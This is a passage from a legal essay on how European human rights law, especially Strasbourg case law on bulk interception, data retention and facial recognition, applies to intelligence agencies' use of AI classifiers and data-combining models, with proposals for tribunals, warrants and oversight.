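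To repeat the result, the tribunal needs the original email, the exact model version, the threshold and anything else the agency gave the model. The agency may have deleted the email by November, as its retention rules require. Keeping everyone's emails in case they complain would intrude on their privacy. A better rule would be to keep the material that led to a flag for as long as the flag has consequences for someone, such as a place on a watchlist, and to suspend deletion once that person complains.

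If the tribunal has all this, it can check a fixed classifier's score by running the classifier once. A language model's answers can vary, so the tribunal should run it repeatedly. If the model flags the email in 97 of 100 runs, the original flag was a stable result, but if it does so in only eight, the agency acted on a result that was largely chance.

The tribunal should also compare the flag with what the agency later found out about the agent, because repeating a result does not show that it was right. A classifier that reacts to a freight company's name will produce the same false alarm every time.

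### What counts as a reason, and who corrects a mistake?

The model's score of 0.97 for the email explains why an analyst opened it, but hardly why border police should stop the sender. If the analyst read the email and recorded her own reasons for suspecting him, the tribunal can assess those reasons as it would in any other case. If she recorded only that the score was high, the tribunal should normally find the decision to stop him unjustified.

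The agency might fairly reply that a score from a well-tested model is evidence, just as a tip from a reliable informant is, but the tribunal would then need to know how often the model's flags are right.

The agent may never see these reasons, but the tribunal could still publish a useful ruling. For instance, it could hold that a score alone does not justify adding someone's address to the list of strong selectors. The public would then learn how the law limits AI models, without the ruling revealing whom the agency had flagged.

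French law offers a starting point for correcting false inferences. In cases about state security files, the Council of State has held that the responsible authority must correct or delete information about a person that is inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. The judges can identify the error themselves, which is essential when the person has not seen the file.

An inference is harder to correct than a wrong date of birth. If a model's summary includes the statement that the agent is "probably arranging controlled exports", the statement is not strictly false even if he is innocent. The tribunal should therefore ask whether the evidence still supports it. If the suspicion depended on an order for gyros, and the gyros turn out to be for camera drones, the agency should delete the statement rather than add a note beside it.

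The agent could have quickly explained the order, but nobody can ask him about it without revealing the interception. A lawyer acting for him in closed hearings could reduce this problem by interviewing him about his business before reading the secret file. She would then know what innocent explanations to look for without having to disclose anything.

The correction must also reach everyone who received the error. The agency should remove the agent from the watchlist, tell any foreign partner that received the error, and check whether his email was used as a training example of smuggling. If it was, the next version of the model may flag other people who write like him. A tribunal that finds such an error should refer it to the supervisor, who can look for other people the model flagged for the same reason. The tribunal should also order the correction. The French commission can only recommend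 one, although the government has so far followed all its recommendations.

### Contesting a lead that began with a model

Suppose police receive a tip from the agency, watch the agent's warehouse and find missile components. At his trial, the prosecution relies on the components and the testimony of the officers who found them. The classifier's score does not appear in the evidence, even though police would not have investigated him without it.

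In Britain the agent might never learn about the score. The Investigatory Powers Act generally excludes intercepted messages from legal proceedings, along with anything that would reveal the interception. This protects secret methods and stops the prosecution from using the messages against him, but it also stops him from challenging how the case began. Elsewhere, the EU Court of Justice has a rule on excluding evidence that a party cannot effectively comment on, but it might not help him because it covers only evidence and the score was a lead.

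Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak foresaw in 2021 that criminal investigations might move from targeted surveillance towards bulk interception. The police would use intercepted information to make searches and arrests, which would then produce the evidence for a trial.

The Strasbourg Court considered a closely related issue in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a former teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data indicated that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The Court found his trial unfair because he had no proper opportunity to challenge the data. But it accepted that intelligence data can be valuable evidence and that a defendant has no absolute right to see all of it. If some is withheld, the trial must include adequate safeguards to compensate.

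The case suggests that a court could not convict the Lagos agent based mainly on a score he had no effective way to contest. The case helps him less if the score only led the police to his warehouse.

*Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age* argues that protection should start earlier, with a stricter standard of suspicion before investigators may act on bulk analysis. One reason is that many defendants accept a plea deal, so no judge tests the evidence. The article adds that judges have no clear criteria for assessing the reliability of suspicions generated by software. It recommends that defendants have access to digital tools and know how the authorities processed the data.

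That access would be valuable, but giving the agent's lawyers all the raw data could expose millions of other people's emails and would reveal secret methods. An independent expert with security clearance could instead test the model on the agent's email and report to the judge. The disadvantage is that the agent would have to trust someone he did not choose, but that is better than having nobody test the model.

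A judge asked for a search warrant also needs to know that the suspicion began with a model, because this changes the weight of the other evidence. Suppose one in 100 people the classifier flags is a smuggler. The police then discover that the agent ships through a port used by 50% of the flagged smugglers but only 5% of the flagged innocent people. This raises the odds that he is a smuggler tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%.

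If the classifier flags people largely because they use that port, nearly everyone it flags will use it, innocent or not. The discovery then adds almost nothing, and the probability stays close to 1%. Police officers could sincerely present the port as independent confirmation, because they do not know what influenced the score. An agency that passes on a lead from a model should therefore tell the police how often such leads prove right and what information the model used, and the police should tell the judge both.

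## State monitoring with AI that involves no interception

A state can learn a great deal about the Lagos shipping agent without tapping a cable. His phone company stores records of his calls, a data broker sells the movements of his phone, cameras at the port have filmed his face, and a visa office has a file on his family. Each source may reveal little by itself, but AI makes them more useful together because it can match millions of records that nobody has time to compare by hand.

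The Strasbourg Court's four stages of bulk interception begin with the capture of communications, so they do not directly cover monitoring that involves no interception. In several judgments since 2022, the Court has applied parts of its bulk interception test to other kinds of monitoring. It has applied the test most fully to phone and internet records and less fully to cameras. It has not ruled on an AI model that combines data from many sources.

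### Phone and internet records

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law that made phone and internet companies keep communications data on all their users for six months, in case the authorities wanted it. The Court held the state responsible for this storage because the law compelled the companies to do it. It analysed storage and access separately, because storage interferes with privacy even if no official looks at the data, and access is a further interference.

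The Court then required the same safeguards for storing and accessing a phone company's records as for secret surveillance, with the necessary adjustments, because those records can reveal as much about a person as communications data intercepted in bulk (paragraphs 394 and 395). A state can no longer avoid those safeguards by having companies store the data instead of intercepting it itself.

Bulgaria already required a judge's permission for access, but the judges had little information on which to decide. Prosecutors applying during a criminal case did not have to explain why they needed the data. No applicant had to attach supporting documents, and the judges did not have to give reasons. Data obtained in a criminal case went into the case file, where anyone entitled to see the file could read it. The Court also found fault with the arrangements for deletion, oversight, notification and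 remedies. It accepted the emergency procedure, which let the authorities obtain data without prior permission if a terrorist offence was imminent but required a judge to review the request within 24 hours.

*Podchasov v. Russia*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2024, also concerned the content of messages. Russian law required messaging services to store all messages for six months and communications data for a year, and to help the security services decrypt the messages. In 2017 the Federal Security Service demanded information for decrypting the chats of six Telegram users. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, took the case to the Court.

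The law required a court order for access, but messaging services also had to install equipment that gave the security services direct remote access, so officials could bypass the order without anyone noticing. The Court considered such a system "particularly prone to abuse". It described the duty to show the company an authorisation as an important safeguard. No court has applied this reasoning to an AI model, but it would fit a model connected to a phone company's database. A rule requiring authorisation protects people better if somebody outside the agency can refuse to release the data, which is no longer possible once the agency has copied the dataset onto its own servers.

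The Court also held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because it would weaken security for all users, including people who posed no threat. Most of the Court's surveillance rulings concern missing procedures, which a government can add. Here the Court objected to the duty itself, so a better warrant probably would not have met the objection.

*Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, dealt with a Polish law that required companies to retain data for 12 months. Police and intelligence services could consult the data at any time, without the companies' involvement, for any of their statutory tasks. The applicants were the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised campaigning organisations. None could prove that the state had watched them, but the Court let them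 challenge the law itself because Poland offered no effective remedy.

The Court held that if a system for retaining data violates Article 8, the authorities' access to and use of the data also violate it. It had reached the same conclusion in February 2024 in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024). This is stricter than the global assessment in *Big Brother Watch*, where strong safeguards at one stage may make up for weak ones at another. An agency that ran a model on unlawfully retained phone records could not make the analysis lawful by showing that the model was accurate and the analysts careful.

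The rule's scope is less clear. In the Polish case the Court objected both to general and indiscriminate retention and to the lack of minimum safeguards against abuse, so a government could argue that general retention with excellent safeguards would be lawful. That argument looks weak because the Court endorsed the EU Court of Justice's findings in an Irish case about the same kind of retention.

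### Facial recognition in Moscow and London

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist holding a protest banner. Police found photographs and a video of him, without his name, on a public Telegram channel and identified him within two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest, and according to Glukhin they told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to announce a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

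In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, based on how quickly they identified him, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's failure to answer a direct question about it. With AI monitoring of any kind, a government that keeps no record of what its software did may find that the Court accepts the complainant's account.

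The Court had strong doubts about the Russian law, which allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice". The law did not limit the situations, purposes or categories of people involved. The government did not point to any procedures for authorising the technology or for examining and storing the results, or to any supervision or remedies. These missing safeguards include most of the eight criteria for bulk interception, although the Court drew them from its case law on police databases and did not divide facial recognition into stages.

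It instead graded the intrusion, requiring a high level of justification for facial recognition and the highest for live recognition, which searches for people as they walk past a camera. For bulk interception, by contrast, the scale of intrusion rises as the process moves towards an analyst reading a message. A live camera system compares faces and can send police officers to an underground station within minutes, so most of the intrusion may be over before any analyst examines anything.

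Cocito (2024), commenting on *Glukhin v. Russia* on the blog Strasbourg Observers, reads the judgment as making blanket use of facial recognition to identify protesters unlawful unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. This reading may be too generous to governments, because the Court based its finding of a violation mainly on the peaceful nature of the protest and the triviality of the offence, which better rules would not have changed. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general, so a police force that uses it to look for murder suspects can easily distinguish its case from Glukhin's.

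The High Court in London has since examined a system with many more rules, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition. The New Law Journal reported that the court dismissed a challenge to the force's policy on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy met the Convention's requirement of a proper legal basis. The police compare faces with a watchlist, and the system automatically deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match. According to SCC Online, the court also held that adding people to a watchlist does not intrude further on innocent passers-by.

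That holds for a face that matches nothing, but a longer list gives each passer-by more chances of a false match. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of error, a list of 1,000 faces would falsely match about one passer-by in 1,000, and a list of 10,000 about one in 100. The police could compensate by requiring a closer match, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

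### Bank records

In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy*, decided on 8 January 2026, the European Court of Human Rights extended its case law beyond communications and cameras to banking data. Italy's tax authority had asked banks for the account details and transaction histories of two residents. The banks told the residents about the requests and said they would comply, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Privacy and tax information powers*. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the law left the authorities "unfettered discretion" over the conditions and scope of such requests. It indicated that Italy needs specific rules on when officials may access banking data, and effective judicial or independent review.

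The banks had collected these data for their own business, and nobody had hidden the requests from the customers. The ruling therefore supports safeguards on access even without interception or secrecy. But it concerned requests about particular taxpayers. A tax authority that ran a model on everyone's accounts would raise a different problem, because it might need to make only one request to each bank.

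### Britain's bulk personal datasets

British law also regulates data that an intelligence agency acquires in bulk by means other than interception. Like the Dutch bulk datasets, a British bulk personal dataset, such as a passport register, mostly concerns people of no interest to the agency. The agencies used such datasets for years before the government acknowledged them in March 2015. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2016 that the practice had violated Article 8 until that acknowledgement.

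Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needs a warrant, issued by a minister and approved by a Judicial Commissioner, to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset. A warrant may cover one dataset or a class of datasets. The Act therefore requires independent approval to keep and search the data, however the agency obtained them. This requirement is the best evidence that part of the staged approach can work without interception.

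In 2024 Parliament created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The factors for deciding whether a dataset qualifies include the nature of the data, whether people made the data public or agreed to their publication, and how widely the data are already known or used. News archives and online encyclopaedias fairly clearly qualify. The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, grants the authorisation. A Judicial Commissioner approves it, but reviews only whether the dataset belongs in the lighter regime. Once a commissioner has approved a category, the agency can add more datasets of that kind without returning to a commissioner.

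David Anderson, who reviewed bulk powers in 2016, recommended a change of this kind in 2023. The case for it is that a university can download a public collection of news articles and train a translation model on it the same afternoon, while an agency would have needed a warrant signed by a minister. Requiring a warrant protects hardly anyone if the articles are already on millions of computers, and it takes up time that commissioners could spend on more sensitive requests.

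But the Strasbourg Court has never treated expectations of privacy as decisive. In *Glukhin* it described them as a significant factor but "not necessarily conclusive", and it listed earlier cases in which authorities had interfered with people's private lives by keeping records of purely public activities. The photographs of Glukhin were on a public channel. An agency that collected millions of such photographs could argue that the people in them had little expectation of privacy, and then use the photographs to identify any face.

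The test also applies to one dataset at a time, whereas a model can search many together. Suppose an agency holds the movements of 5 million phones, without names, under a full warrant. It finds that 40,000 of the phones were near a port on Monday and that 300 of those were at a certain freight depot on Thursday. One of the 300 spends every night at a house where a public directory lists a single resident. The agency can get the name from the directory, which might count as almost harmless under the lighter regime.

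The lighter regime seems reasonable for an encyclopaedia used to teach a model a language, but much less reasonable for any dataset that an agency uses to find or identify people. IPCO also said that the intended use of a dataset for machine learning might raise the expectation of privacy. A commissioner who can review only a dataset's label has limited means of taking that use into account.

The 2024 Act also covers datasets that stay with another organisation. An agency needs a minister's warrant and a commissioner's approval to search one without copying it. This closes a gap, because an agency with a permanent connection to another organisation's database can learn as much as one that owns a copy.

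### The national security exclusions in AI law

The EU's AI Act sets some limits on such analysis. For example, it prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or camera footage, and it allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person.

Article 2(3) removes much of this protection where intelligence agencies are concerned. The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and private contractors can benefit from this exclusion too. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act does apply if police use the same system against burglars, though the intelligence agency's own use remains outside it. An intelligence service could therefore build the kind of face database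 that the Act prohibits others from building, although national law and the Convention might prevent it.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has an even wider exclusion than the EU's. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whereas the EU's exclusion is limited by the word "exclusively". The treaty's exclusion rests on the understanding that the state will respect its own democratic institutions and international human rights law, which for European states includes the European Convention on Human Rights.

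Ten parties, including the EU and the United States, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, according to *La protection des droits de l’homme à l’ère de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), a working paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to enter into force, and then binds only those that have ratified it.

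Article 8 of the European Convention has no comparable exclusion. National security can justify an interference, but the government must still show that it does. Much therefore depends on judgments about phone records and cameras, none of which concerned a modern AI model reading files. The Court is also slow to rule. The Bulgarian applicants applied in 2012 and received a judgment in 2022, by which time the software available to the police had changed substantially.

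### How the Council of Europe applies the interception cases

The Council of Europe's handbook on human rights and AI draws on the interception cases. Its chapter on policing, *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, discusses AI-based surveillance under the heading of interception and secret surveillance. It recommends accessible and foreseeable laws, a legitimate aim and robust oversight, with judicial protection where appropriate. It also warns that a judge who endorses a security service's actions without checking the facts does not satisfy Article 8.

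The handbook cites *Big Brother Watch* repeatedly, but it lists the six older safeguards from criminal investigations and does not set out the four stages or the eight criteria. The Council of Europe applies the principles of the interception cases to AI without explaining how to divide an AI system's work into steps that somebody can check. The handbook does not bind the Court, but it will probably influence officials who have to write rules before any judgment exists.

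It also refers to Convention 108+, the modernised version of the organisation's data protection convention. Convention 108+ allows exceptions for national security but requires independent and effective review and supervision of processing for that purpose. For the states it binds, this requirement covers purchased and public data as well as intercepted messages.

### Combining data without a clear starting point

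Interception begins with a decision to tap a particular bearer, and an independent body can insist on approving it first. Analysis of existing data often involves no comparable decision. Suppose an agency lawfully holds 20 datasets. In March an analyst links visa files to a register of companies to check one firm. In June a colleague adds phone locations bought from a broker. In September engineers connect a language model to all the data and describe this as an upgrade to the search tool. Anyone on the team can now ask which people near the port have debts and contacts in the missile trade, a capability that nobody approved, although each dataset was approved separately.

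The difficulty varies with the source:

| Source | Where somebody could authorise | What the Strasbourg cases provide |
|---|---|---|
| Retained phone records | The request to the company | The safeguards for secret surveillance, adjusted as necessary |
| Cameras | The introduction of facial recognition, and each watchlist | Detailed rules, with the highest justification for live use |
| Bank records | The request to the bank | Specific rules on access and independent review |
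| Purchased or public data | The purchase or download | Storing data about private life is an interference; no ruling on AI analysis |
| Another agency's files | The transfer, or the first shared search | An argument by analogy from the cases on access |
| All of these together | No fixed point | No ruling |

When the state buys data, it may not be responsible for how they were first collected. In the Bulgarian case, the state was responsible for the companies' storage of data because the law required it, but a broker who tracks phones for advertising does so on their own initiative. The state is still responsible for the data it buys and keeps. The Dutch overseer found that bought datasets had looser rules even though they were more often sensitive, which shows that the method of acquisition is a poor guide to how intrusive the data are.

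Germany's constitutional court avoided the problem in its ruling on police data analysis by treating the analysis as a new interference, whatever the origin of the data. Strasbourg case law provides a starting point for a similar argument. The European Court of Human Rights considers how the authorities use and process records, and "the results that may be obtained", when it decides whether stored information affects private life. A model that turns visa files and phone locations into a list of suspects changes those results considerably. A challenger could therefore argue that connecting the model to the records is a further interference, just as access was in *Ekimdzhiev*. The Court has not yet accepted this argument for data that an agency already lawfully holds.

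Nobody could authorise every combination of datasets, because twenty datasets can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. Analysts also combine data all day, and requiring permission to compare an address on a visa form with one in a company register would stop ordinary work. Screening of air passengers is easier to control because the records arrive for each flight and officials set the criteria beforehand.

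A workable rule could require an agency to get approval before it first lets a model search across datasets that staff could not realistically have compared by hand, and again before it moves from general results to a particular person. The application would describe the kinds of question the model may answer. In the example, the engineers would have needed approval in September, but the analyst who checked one firm in March would not. Agencies would sometimes disagree with their overseers about what counts as a new capability, so the supervisor would need a log of every connection and every query. With existing data, continuous supervision has to provide much of the protection that prior authorisation provides for cable interception.

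Transferring the bulk interception test too completely is also dangerous. The Court did not require reasonable suspicion for bulk interception, partly because agencies mostly direct it at people abroad and see only part of any one person's traffic. Passport files, tax records and street cameras mainly concern people within the country, whom the police can investigate individually. Together, these sources may show much more of a person's life than the packets that cross one bearer.

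Those reasons for dispensing with suspicion are therefore weak when a state analyses its own residents. In the Polish case, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the rules on targeted surveillance because they did not require judges to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. If an official asks a model to assemble everything the state holds about one woman in Leeds, the request is much closer to targeted surveillance than to a search of foreign cable traffic, and a judge should ask what she is suspected of doing.
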